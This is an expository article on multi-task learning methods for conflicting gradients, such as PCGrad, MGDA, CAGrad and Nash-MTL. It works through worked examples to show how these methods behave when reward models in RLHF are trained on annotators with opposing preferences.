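# What multi-task learning research on conflicting gradients implies for training on disagreeing human feedback

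## Background: annotators, tasks and shared parameters

Multi-task learning trains one neural network on several tasks at once. For example, a self-driving car's network may use the same camera image to estimate how far away each object is and to identify which pixels show road, cars or pedestrians. Both tasks use most of the same parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Much of the research in this field studies what happens when the tasks need different values for those numbers.

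Developers train the large language models behind chatbots partly on people's judgments about which of two responses is better, and people often disagree. If we treat each person as a task, results about conflicting tasks in multi-task learning might predict how disagreement affects a model. How well they predict this depends on how both kinds of training work.

### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn human judgments into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well under the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which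 also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but RLHF still has the most influence on style and tone.

Annotators are the people who supply the judgments. In a comparison, an annotator reads one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that this format is used because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

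Lambert uses the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to show how much the format of responses can vary. One response is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other has several lists with headings and ends with advice on when to see a clinician. Sara chooses the first because she prefers short answers, while David chooses the second because he prefers detailed ones. Neither has made a mistake. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) counts such differences in taste among the sources of noise in preference data, but the term fits poorly here because Sara and David would each make the same choice again.

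Real comparisons seldom isolate one difference like this. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which a two-word answer about South Africa's president lost to a two-sentence one. The short answer also named the wrong man, so we can't tell from the label whether length mattered.

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with a linear layer that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, 4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, and the score is a weighted sum of these features, $w^\top\phi(x,y)$.

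Annotators never supply scores, so training has to infer them from comparisons. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) as a logistic function of the score difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

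The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all comparisons in the dataset:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the winner scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

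This formula has no term for the annotator. It assumes that one reward function underlies everyone's choices. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list differences between annotators among the ways real data violate that assumption.

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from before this step. In the notation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the best possible policy has the form

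$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the short answer about sleep scores higher than the long one by exactly $\beta$, its odds against the long one rise by a factor of about 2.7. Whatever compromise the reward model reaches between Sara and David therefore passes directly into what users read. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss, so the problem of disagreement comes along with it.

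### What one gradient step does

Training lowers a loss in many small steps. The gradient $g = \nabla L(\theta)$ is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves all parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number, the learning rate.

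A step that lowers one loss also changes others. Let $g_S$ be the gradient of the loss on Sara's comparisons and $g_D$ the gradient of the loss on David's. A small step that uses only Sara's gradient changes David's loss by approximately $-\eta\, g_S^\top g_D$. His loss falls if $g_S^\top g_D$ is positive, stays about the same if it is zero, and rises if it is negative.

### Several tasks in one network

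A task, in this literature, is a set of examples with its own loss function. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, write down the design that most deep multi-task systems follow. An encoder $g$ with shared parameters $\theta^{sh}$ turns the input into a representation, and a head $f^t$ with its own parameters $\theta^t$ turns that representation into an answer for task $t$:

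$$f^t\big(g(x;\theta^{sh});\theta^t\big).$$

The encoder is usually much larger than the heads. Each task's loss updates only the encoder and that task's own head, so tasks can interfere with each other only through the encoder.

The simplest training objective is a weighted sum of the losses, $\sum_t c^t L^t$, which is called scalarization when the weights $c^t$ are fixed. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) calls the unweighted sum "unitary scalarization". The weights matter because one setting of the parameters may be better for the first task and another for the second. Sener and Koltun point out that we can't rank the two settings without deciding how much each task counts.

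Sharing parameters is useful when tasks have something in common. A feature that helps to find the edge of a car also helps to estimate its distance, so the data for each task also helps the network learn the other. Crawshaw (2020), in *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, describes designing multi-task networks as a balancing act, since too much sharing makes tasks interfere and too little loses the benefit.

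How well tasks can share a network depends on its capacity, meaning how much it can represent given the size and form of its parameters. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) analyzes this for linear models, where capacity is the number of features that the shared part outputs. One feature is enough for any single task, so when there are at least as many features as tasks, each task can have its own and no information passes between them. Tasks may interfere when there are too few features. A larger shared part therefore reduces interference, but past a certain point it also removes the benefit of sharing.

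Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, states a more general limit in terms of information theory. Let $Z$ be the shared representation, $C$ its capacity in bits and $Y^{(t)}$ the labels of task $t$. Then

$$\sum_t I(Z;Y^{(t)}) \le C + TC(Y).$$

The left side is the sum of the information the representation carries about each task's labels. The last term, the total correlation, measures how strongly the tasks' labels depend on one another. If the labels are independent across tasks, that term is zero, and doubling the number of tasks at fixed capacity halves the upper limit on the average information per task. One remedy is capacity separation, which gives each task some parameters that the other tasks do not update.

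Modeling annotators with opposite preferences need not take much capacity. If Sara always picks the shorter response and David always picks the longer one, a single feature, the difference in length, predicts both their labels. A shared encoder can work equally well for both if they have separate heads, because Sara's head can give that feature a negative weight and David's a positive one.

### Gradient conflict and negative transfer

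Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two task gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

$$\cos\phi_{ij} = \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert} < 0.$$

A small step along one task's descent direction then raises the other task's loss. The same authors add that such conflicts are "not detrimental on their own", as an example shows. Suppose Sara's and David's gradients are equally long and at 120 degrees to each other, so their cosine is −0.5. A small gradient descent step on the sum of their losses still lowers both. If David's gradient is three times as long as Sara's, the same kind of step raises Sara's loss. *PiKE* (2025), which proposes a method for mixing training data, uses a stricter definition that covers only cases like the second. Under this definition, a task conflicts at a given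 iteration if its gradient has a negative dot product with the gradient of the total loss. Percentages of "conflicting" steps from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Negative transfer occurs when a model performs worse on a task after joint training than after training on that task alone. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) define transfer gain as the joint result minus the single-task result, so negative transfer is a gain below zero. They call it strong if it persists at every weighting of the tasks, and weak if a better weighting would remove it. For Sara, the baseline would be a reward model trained only on her comparisons. If she had labelled fifty of them, that model would probably be poor, and joint training might leave her better off even with a good deal of conflict with David. If she had labelled fifty thousand, she would have less to gain from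 joint training.

Gradient conflict is measured at one moment in training, so it does not determine whether the outcome is negative transfer. At the minimum of a weighted sum of two losses, the two weighted gradients on the shared parameters must cancel, so they either both vanish or point in exactly opposite directions. A cosine of −1 at that minimum reflects a compromise between the tasks, and both may still have gained from sharing parameters. Lower training loss also does not guarantee better performance on new data. Jiang and colleagues tested the link between gradient conflict and transfer on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, by starting from one partly trained network and taking a single joint step with different task weights. Transfer gain and gradient cosine did not correlate strongly, and negative transfer was sometimes worse where the gradients agreed closely.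 They saw the same pattern when they replaced the second task with a penalty on large parameter values, since such a penalty can oppose the main task's gradient and still reduce overfitting. A single step cannot show how conflict builds up over a whole run, but these results show that the cosine alone is not enough to identify negative transfer.

### Annotators as tasks

The proposed analogy treats each annotator as a task. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a classifier this way. Each annotator has a separate head on top of a shared encoder, and the training loss sums over the labels that exist for each text. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, do something similar with demographic groups to detect toxic posts, and they name gradient interference as a typical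 challenge for such designs. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to reward models, with a separate Bradley-Terry reward for each group on top of a common feature extractor.

Even ordinary pooled training, which uses everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, fits the scheme. If annotator $a$ supplied $n_a$ of the $N$ comparisons, the average loss over the whole dataset equals

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} L_a,$$

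which is scalarization with every parameter shared and with weights that depend on how much each person labelled. If Sara did 800 comparisons and David 200, her loss counts four times as much as his, though nobody may have chosen that ratio.

So the formulas carry over easily. Whether the findings do depends on three questions.

Two labels contradict each other only if they give different answers to the same question about the same input. In the driving example, a patch of pixels can be both "car" and "twelve metres away", so those labels can't contradict each other. Sara and David answer the same question, so if both label the sleep comparison, no single pair of scores satisfies both of them. If Sara labels only cooking questions and David only medical ones, one reward function can fit every label by favouring short answers on cooking and long ones on medicine. This resembles the usual multi-task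 problem of handling different inputs with a finite network. But it also teaches the model something false, because the difference in length reflects who labelled which questions, not what cooking requires. Actual datasets often fall in between. In the Gab Hate Corpus, one of the two that Davani and colleagues use, 18 annotators labelled 27,665 social media posts, with about three labels per post, so for any given post, most pairs of annotators did not both label it.

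In multi-task learning, the model normally receives information about which task each input belongs to. Yu and colleagues give the network a code for the task along with the input, and a separate head for each task serves the same purpose. An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the response, not the annotator's identity, so it has to return the same score for Sara as for David. It therefore cannot learn the solution with one length feature and two opposite weights. Gupta and colleagues identify annotators only by group, partly because detailed records on individuals raise privacy concerns, but two members of one group may still disagree.

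Some systems can keep several answers, while others must end with one. The car needs both the distance and the object's type, so it keeps both. Davani and colleagues combine their heads' predictions at test time by majority vote, while Gupta and colleagues allow a weighting that can favour, for example, the group that a post targets. A developer who trains one policy for everybody must also reduce Sara's and David's scores to a single number before the policy can learn from it. In that case, separate heads postpone the choice between the two scores until the reward model is finished. A service that knows its users could keep both scores and give Sara short answers and David long ones, but it would still need a rule for new users who have never labelled anything.

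## Theory: how gradient-conflict methods change an update

A gradient descent step on a sum of losses can raise one of them. Researchers in multi-task learning have proposed many methods to make this happen less often. Most compute each task's gradient $g_i$ separately, combine the gradients into one direction $d$, and update the shared parameters with $d$ in place of the summed gradient. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the loss of task $i$ then changes by about $-\eta\, g_i^\top d$. The methods differ in how they compute $d$. Controlled comparisons are needed to determine whether they beat a well-chosen weighted sum in practice.

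Two shared parameters are enough to show how the methods differ. Let Sara's gradient be $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and David's be $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −4 and their cosine is about −0.71, so they conflict. The plain sum is $(3, 1)$. Its dot product is 12 with Sara's gradient and −2 with David's, so a small step lowers Sara's loss and raises David's.

### MGDA: the shortest average

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun adapted to deep networks, considers every weighted average of the task gradients and uses the shortest one:

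$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\lVert \sum_t \alpha_t g_t \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_t \ge 0,\ \ \sum_t \alpha_t = 1.$$

With two tasks, the weighted averages form the line segment between the tips of the two gradients, and the weight on $g_1$ has a simple formula:

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2-g_1)^\top g_2}{\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $\alpha = 6/26 \approx 0.23$, which gives $d \approx (0.15, 0.77)$. The shortest line from the origin to a segment meets it at a right angle, unless it meets it at an endpoint. That makes the dot product of $d$ with both gradients the same, 0.62, so both losses fall equally fast.

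MGDA gives David's short gradient more than three times the weight of Sara's long one. Its step is also never longer than the shortest task gradient, so once one task is almost learned, learning on the others slows down too.

Désidéri proved that if the shortest weighted average of the gradients is not zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers every loss. If it is zero, no direction lowers every loss at once, and the current parameters are called Pareto-stationary.

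### PCGrad: removing the conflicting part

Yu and colleagues proposed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It leaves gradients alone unless they conflict. If $g_i^\top g_j < 0$, it replaces $g_i$ with

$$g_i - \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j.$$

The subtraction removes the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$, leaving a gradient perpendicular to $g_j$. Sara's gradient becomes $(2, 2)$, and a small step using it lowers her loss without changing David's. David's becomes $(0, 1)$, which similarly lowers his loss without changing Sara's. Their sum, $(2, 3)$, lowers both losses. Some later papers, such as *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026), average the projected gradients instead of adding them, which gives $(1, 1.5)$, a vector in the same direction.

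Yu and colleagues hypothesize that the harm comes from three conditions occurring together, not from conflict alone. Although the gradients in the example conflict, a small plain step lowers the total loss by 10 per unit of learning rate, compared with 9 for PCGrad's step.

- The gradients conflict.
- Their lengths are very different. The measure is $\Phi = 2\lVert g_1\rVert\lVert g_2\rVert / (\lVert g_1\rVert^2+\lVert g_2\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as they grow apart. In the example it is 0.63.
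- The curvature of the total loss is high along the step, meaning that the gradient itself changes quickly.

Curvature matters because real steps are not infinitely small. A better approximation of the new loss is

$$L_i(\theta-\eta d) \approx L_i(\theta) - \eta\, g_i^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, d^\top H_i\, d,$$

where $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of $L_i$. The gradient predicts only the middle term. If the last term is large and positive, the task with the long gradient gains less than predicted and the other task loses more. The optimizer can then jump back and forth between the walls of a steep valley without moving along its floor.

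*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this on a two-parameter problem adapted from Yu and colleagues. Ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, using the Adam optimizer, got stuck from two of five starting points, but PCGrad and MGDA did not. Yu and colleagues also looked for the three conditions in a neural network learning two simulated robot tasks, reaching and pressing a button. Curvature was high throughout the first 100 iterations. When the gradients conflicted, they usually met the theory's condition on angle and length until PCGrad began to learn the second task. This fits their explanation, but the evidence comes from one pair of tasks, and the timing alone can't show that the conditions held learning back.

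### Two theorems about PCGrad

Theorem 1 assumes two convex, differentiable losses and that the gradient of their sum changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. With a learning rate of at most $1/L$, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the cosine between the two gradients is −1.

The exception comes straight from the proof. When the gradients conflict, each step lowers the total loss by at least

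$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,(1-\cos^2\phi_{12})\,\lVert g_1+g_2\rVert^2,$$

and this is zero at a cosine of −1. Suppose David's gradient were $(-1, 0)$. The plain sum, $(3, 0)$, would still lower the total loss, but each projection would remove the entire gradient and PCGrad would halt. Yu and colleagues reply that training uses random samples of the data, so an exact −1 is unlikely, and that they saw no slow convergence near it either. Their reply is weaker for preference data, where two people who mark opposite responses in the same comparison produce exactly opposite gradients on it.

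"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" proves a similar result without assuming convexity: PCGrad either reaches a point where the cosine between task gradients is −1 or finds one where the total gradient is almost zero. The bound on the number of steps this takes contains the factor $1/(1-a^2)$, where $a$ is the most negative cosine during training. This factor is about 5 for a cosine of −0.9 and 50 for −0.99.

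Theorem 2 compares a single PCGrad step with a single plain step from the same point. Let $\ell$ be a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step, and let

$$\xi = (1-\cos^2\phi_{12})\,\frac{\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2}{\lVert g_1+g_2\rVert^2}.$$

PCGrad's step then leaves the total loss no higher than the plain step does if

- (a) $\cos\phi_{12} \le -\Phi$, so the conflict is strong relative to the difference in length;
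- (b) $\ell \ge \xi L$, so the curvature is high;
- (c) $\eta \ge 2/(\ell-\xi L)$, so the learning rate is large.

The running example meets (a), because −0.71 is below −0.63. But condition (b) fails, because $\xi$ is 1.3 and $\ell$ can't exceed $L$. The theorem therefore doesn't apply here, even though PCGrad lowers both losses. If David's gradient were $(-1, 0.2)$, almost directly opposed to Sara's, $\xi$ would be about 0.11 and all three conditions could hold.

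Condition (c) of Theorem 2 requires a learning rate of at least $2/L$, while Theorem 1 allows at most $1/L$, so no learning rate satisfies both. An inequality in the proof of Theorem 2 also implies that a plain gradient descent step at a rate that high doesn't lower the total loss. Theorem 2 therefore shows only that PCGrad does at least as well as gradient descent that is overshooting, a problem that a smaller learning rate could also fix. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may also help when they don't hold, though the theorem doesn't establish that.

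### CAGrad: staying near the average

Liu and colleagues wanted a method that still minimizes the average loss. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and searches nearby for the direction that does most for the worst-off task:

$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i^\top d \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert d-g_0\rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0\rVert.$$

A direct search would have to set one number for every parameter in the network. Liu and colleagues show that it's enough to find one weight per task. If $g_w$ is the resulting weighted average of the gradients, the direction is

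$$d = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{g_w}{\lVert g_w\rVert}.$$

The constant $c$ sets how far the direction may move from the average gradient. At $c=0$ CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and as $c$ grows large it turns into MGDA. In the example, the average gradient is $g_0 = (1.5, 0.5)$, and $c=0.5$ gives a direction of about $(0.94, 1.06)$, which lowers Sara's loss quickly and David's very slightly. For any $c$ below about 0.45, David's loss still rises, so CAGrad can reduce conflict without removing it.

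### Nash-MTL: a bargaining solution

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, model the choice of direction as a negotiation. Each task gains $g_i^\top d$, and if there is no agreement the parameters stay where they are. They use the bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash, which maximizes the product of the gains, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

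$$\max_{\lVert d\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i \log\big(g_i^\top d\big).$$

The solution has the form $d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$, where the weights satisfy $G^\top G\,\alpha = 1/\alpha$. The columns of $G$ are the task gradients, and $1/\alpha$ is the vector of reciprocal weights. Nash-MTL approximates the weights by solving a series of easier problems.

With two tasks, the Nash-MTL update has the same direction as the sum of the two gradients after each is divided by its own length. For Sara and David, that sum is about $(0.54, 1.31)$. Multiplying Sara's loss by ten would change nothing, because Nash-MTL ignores the scale of each loss. Navon and colleagues consider this a strength, since otherwise one large gradient can dominate. In pooled training, each person's weight depends on how many comparisons they labelled. Under Nash-MTL, that number would affect the direction only by changing how accurately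 each person's gradient reflects their preferences. This would protect people who labelled little, but it would also give a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one.

The table shows how fast each loss in the example changes per unit of learning rate. The directions differ in length, so the useful comparison is between the two losses in each row.

| Method | Direction | Sara's loss | David's loss |
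|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | −12 | +2 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | −8 | −1 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (0.94, 1.06) | −3.76 | −0.12 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.54, 1.31) | −2.16 | −0.77 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | −0.62 | −0.62 |

Three of these rows are cases of a single formula. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) considers the direction $d$ that maximizes a mean of the tasks' gains minus $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2$. The arithmetic mean gives the plain average of the gradients, the geometric mean gives Nash-MTL, and the minimum gives MGDA. A developer who picks one of these methods therefore also picks a rule for trading one task's gain against another's. If the tasks are people, the rule determines how much each person's preferences count.

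### What the guarantees promise

For most of these methods, the theory guarantees only that training approaches a Pareto-stationary point. This is weaker than Pareto optimality, where no other setting of the parameters is better for one task and at least as good for all the others. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* that every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but that a Pareto-stationary point need not be Pareto-optimal when the losses aren't convex, as is generally the case for deep networks.

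Hu and colleagues give a simple test for the weaker property. If $d$ is always a weighted average of the task gradients and never has a negative dot product with any of them, training approaches Pareto stationarity, and the remaining distance shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps. The Nash-MTL theorem assumes that no task's gradient is a combination of the others until training reaches a Pareto-stationary point. Exactly opposite gradients are combinations of each other, but training is already at a Pareto-stationary point when they occur.

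These results don't determine which compromise the model will reach. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ measures how strongly a reward model favours long answers. Let Sara's loss be $(\theta+1)^2$ and David's $(\theta-1)^2$. Every value from −1 to 1 is Pareto-stationary, because any move within that range helps one of them and hurts the other. Gradient descent on the plain sum ends at 0. MGDA and PCGrad, taking small steps, stop as soon as they enter the range. They stop near David's optimum of 1 if $\theta$ starts at 3, and near Sara's optimum of −1 if it starts at −3. With these two methods, the outcome therefore depends on the pretrained model's initial leaning, even though both runs meet the guarantee.

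Liu and colleagues raised this objection to MGDA and PCGrad, and designed CAGrad to address it. If $c$ is less than 1, the distance from $d$ to $g_0$ is always less than the length of $g_0$, so $d$ can't be zero or point against the average gradient while that gradient is nonzero. They prove that CAGrad then converges to a stationary point of the average loss, which in this example is 0. But the goal is then a weighted sum again, so somebody still has to choose the weights.

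Zhu and colleagues instead make the choice explicit in their method, GradOPS, which is designed to fix a flaw in PCGrad. With three or more tasks, PCGrad can bring back a conflict it has already removed, because it projects a gradient against the other tasks' gradients one at a time in random order. GradOPS projects each conflicting gradient against all the others at once, so the result is perpendicular to every one of them. For Sara and David this gives the same two vectors as PCGrad, $(2,2)$ and $(0,1)$. Any sum of these with positive weights lowers both losses, and one adjustable number shifts the weights towards the tasks that are already improving fast or towards those that lag behind. GradOPS is still only guaranteed to reach Pareto stationarity, and it also halts when two gradients are exactly opposed.

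MGDA can stall when two gradients are nearly opposite, even if most tasks agree. Hu and colleagues trained an image classifier on data from ten clients while an attacker sent a noisy, reversed copy of one client's gradient. MGDA put almost half the weight on each of these two gradients, which nearly cancelled, so the remaining step was tiny. Limiting the weight of any single gradient restored progress, but some steps then raised some clients' losses. Two annotators with honest but opposite tastes could also produce nearly opposite gradients.

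### Cost per step

Computing a gradient takes a backward pass through the network, from the loss to the parameters. A plain sum of the task losses needs one backward pass per step, however many tasks there are, while separate gradients for the shared parameters normally need one per task. When Sener and Koltun trained a network to recognize 40 facial attributes, MGDA took 429.9 hours. They cut this to 16.1 hours, with slightly lower error, by computing the task weights from gradients with respect to the shared representation, which a single backward pass provides for all tasks. Navon and colleagues found that the same shortcut made Nash-MTL much worse.

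On ten simulated robot tasks, a plain shared model took 7.3 seconds per training episode, compared with 9.7 for PCGrad, 20.9 for CAGrad and 40.7 for Nash-MTL. Recomputing Nash-MTL's weights only once every 100 steps reduced its time to 7.9 seconds and its success rate from 91% to 87%. CAGrad can similarly compute separate gradients for only a sample of the tasks at each step. *CRLoMTL* (2026) still lists extra computation as a key problem for many such methods, although it describes one of them, FAMO, as having a constant overhead. For preference data, the amount of extra computation depends on what counts as a task. It would be small for two demographic groups but large for several hundred annotators with a separate gradient each.

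### What the optimizer does to the direction

All these guarantees apply to a step along $d$ itself. But developers usually pass $d$ to an optimizer such as Adam, which mixes it with earlier directions and rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Suppose Adam doubles the first parameter's step relative to the second. PCGrad's direction $(2, 3)$ becomes $(4, 3)$, its dot product with David's gradient falls from 1 to −1, and his loss rises again. *MAdam* (2026) demonstrates such a reversal on an artificial two-task problem.

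How often this happens is unclear. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) measured it in networks that solve physical equations, where the equation and its boundary conditions have separate losses. The experiments used ConFIG, whose direction makes the same angle with every task gradient and conflicts with none of them. No steps conflicted with plain gradient descent, but 12.8% to 64.6% did with Adam, and 51.3% to 86.3% did with momentum, which adds a running average of past directions. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) found the problem far less often with a method that ranks objectives by priority. The intended progress on its secondary objective kept its sign under Adam on 92.3% to 99.8% of steps. That measurement follows a single objective, while *Gradient-Update Mismatch* counts a step as conflicting if any loss would rise, which may explain part of the difference.

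The natural remedy is to correct the step after the optimizer has computed it. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* projects Adam's step onto the nearest one that raises no loss. With this correction alone, Adam had lower error than plain Adam in all ten settings, and in four it also beat every gradient-conflict method that lacked the correction. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, use a rule that needs less computation. It drops each parameter change whose sign differs from that in ConFIG's direction and enlarges the rest to compensate. This improved results by 19% to 28% on three equations, but unlike the projection, it doesn't guarantee that every loss falls.

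## Theory: what happens when two people label the same comparison differently

Gradient-conflict methods search for a step that lowers every task's loss. Whether such a step exists for two annotators who disagree depends on which parameters they share. Sara and David might share a single score, or they might share an encoder but have separate heads. With separate heads, it also matters whether they judge by the same features. The calculations below start from the definitions of the Bradley-Terry loss and each method. Numbers without a named source come from these calculations, not from experiments.

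### Case 1: one shared score

Let A be the short answer about sleep, B the long one, and $D = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ the difference between their scores. Sara picks A, so her loss is $-\log\sigma(D)$. David picks B, so his is $-\log\sigma(-D)$. The gradients of the two losses are

$$g_A = -\big(1-\sigma(D)\big)\nabla D, \qquad g_B = \sigma(D)\,\nabla D,$$

where $\nabla D$ is the gradient of the score difference with respect to the parameters. Both are multiples of the same vector with opposite signs, so their cosine is −1 whenever $\nabla D$ isn't zero. This holds for a network of any size and at any point in training, so extra capacity can't remove the conflict. It also holds for direct preference optimization, where $D$ comes from the policy's own probabilities for the two responses.

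Now suppose that many people label this comparison and a share $p$ of them pick A. The average gradient is

$$\big(\sigma(D) - p\big)\nabla D,$$

which is zero when $\sigma(D) = p$. If 70% pick A, pooled training settles at $D = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The average loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at $D=0$, and no model that gives everyone the same score can do better on this comparison. The individual gradients still oppose each other exactly, but the model has learned something true, namely how many people prefer A.

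The labels enter the average gradient only through $p$. *Conflicting Bundles* (2020) derives a similar result for classifiers. When a layer gives several inputs the same representation, the gradient depends only on the sum of their labels, which should, according to the paper, harm training in the same way as noisy labels. In that case, the network has lost a real difference between the inputs. Sara and David, however, saw the same two responses, so $p$ is the correct prediction for a model that doesn't know who is judging.

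The logistic loss also keeps the majority's labels from overwhelming the minority's. The gradient from a label for A is $1-\sigma(D)$ times as long as $\nabla D$, and the gradient from a label for B is $\sigma(D)$ times as long. When the model predicts A with probability 0.9, each label for B therefore has a gradient nine times as long as each label for A. If 90 of 100 people picked A, the two sides balance, since 90 × 0.1 equals 10 × 0.9. If only 70 did, the labels for B outweigh those for A by 27 to 7, and $D$ falls.

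A developer could avoid the opposition by discarding disputed comparisons, but that would also discard $p$. When *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) substituted undisputed pairs for the same number of pairs on which objectives disagreed, the average reward fell in all nine settings. Those disagreements were between reward scores for different objectives, not between people, so the result is only indirect evidence about annotators.

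### What gradient-conflict methods do with a shared score

If each camp is treated as a task, a model trained with PCGrad or MGDA learns nothing from this comparison. PCGrad's projections reduce both gradients to zero. MGDA weights $g_A$ by $\sigma(D)$ and $g_B$ by $1-\sigma(D)$, which makes their average exactly zero. If the pretrained model starts at $D=-2$, it predicts that 12% of people pick A, and it will keep predicting 12% whether the true share is 51% or 99%.

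Weighting the losses by the size of each camp doesn't help, because the projection removes an opposing gradient of any length. Treating each annotator as a task doesn't help either, because one opponent is enough to cancel a person's whole gradient. PCGrad's convergence theorem allows for stopping at a cosine of −1 as an exception, but PCGrad always stops this way on a single disputed comparison. The methods are working as intended, since no small step can help both camps, and a model has to make some people's loss worse to learn $p$.

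CAGrad does this, provided that its average gradient has the right weights. Liu and colleagues, who designed it, note that the average can be replaced by the gradient of another objective. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, use this option for preference data. Each objective marks its own winner and loser, and the user sets a weight for each objective. With weights $p$ and $1-p$ for the two camps, all the gradients lie along one line, so the most that CAGrad can do for the losing side is to shorten the step:

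$$d = (1-c)\,\big(\sigma(D)-p\big)\,\nabla D.$$

For any $c$ below 1, training still ends at $\sigma(D)=p$. With $c=0.5$ each step is half as long, which doubling the learning rate would undo. Chen and colleagues also cap each objective's weight in the correction, because they argue that the original method can shift too far towards an objective the user cares little about. The cap has no effect here because only one gradient enters the correction and CAGrad rescales it to a fixed length. But if the camps are weighted equally regardless of size, training ends at $\sigma(D)=0.5$ and the information in $p$ is lost again.

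Yu and colleagues expect harm when conflicting gradients have very different lengths and the curvature is high. For the logistic loss, the curvature tends to be low when the lengths differ greatly. If only the final linear layer is training, $D$ is a linear function of the parameters, and the curvature of the pooled loss with respect to $D$ is $\sigma(D)(1-\sigma(D))$. This peaks at 0.25 when $D=0$, where the gradients of two opposing labels are equally long. At $\sigma(D)=0.9$, where one gradient is nine times as long as the other, the curvature is 0.09.

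Their theorem comparing one PCGrad step with one plain step does apply in some cases. A cosine of −1 always satisfies its condition on angle and length, and it also makes $\xi$ zero, which takes care of the condition on curvature. Only the requirement of a large learning rate remains. If $D'$ is the score difference after the plain step, and the model starts below $p$, that requirement becomes

$$\sigma(D') - p \;\ge\; p - \sigma(D).$$

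The condition requires the plain step to overshoot $p$ by at least its starting distance from $p$. With $p=0.7$ and a start at 0.5, the step must reach at least 0.9, where the loss is 0.76. PCGrad does better, with a loss of 0.69, but only because it stays at 0.5. A smaller plain step to 0.7 would lower the loss to 0.61. With $p=0.8$, the step would have to reach a probability of 1.1, so no learning rate satisfies the condition.

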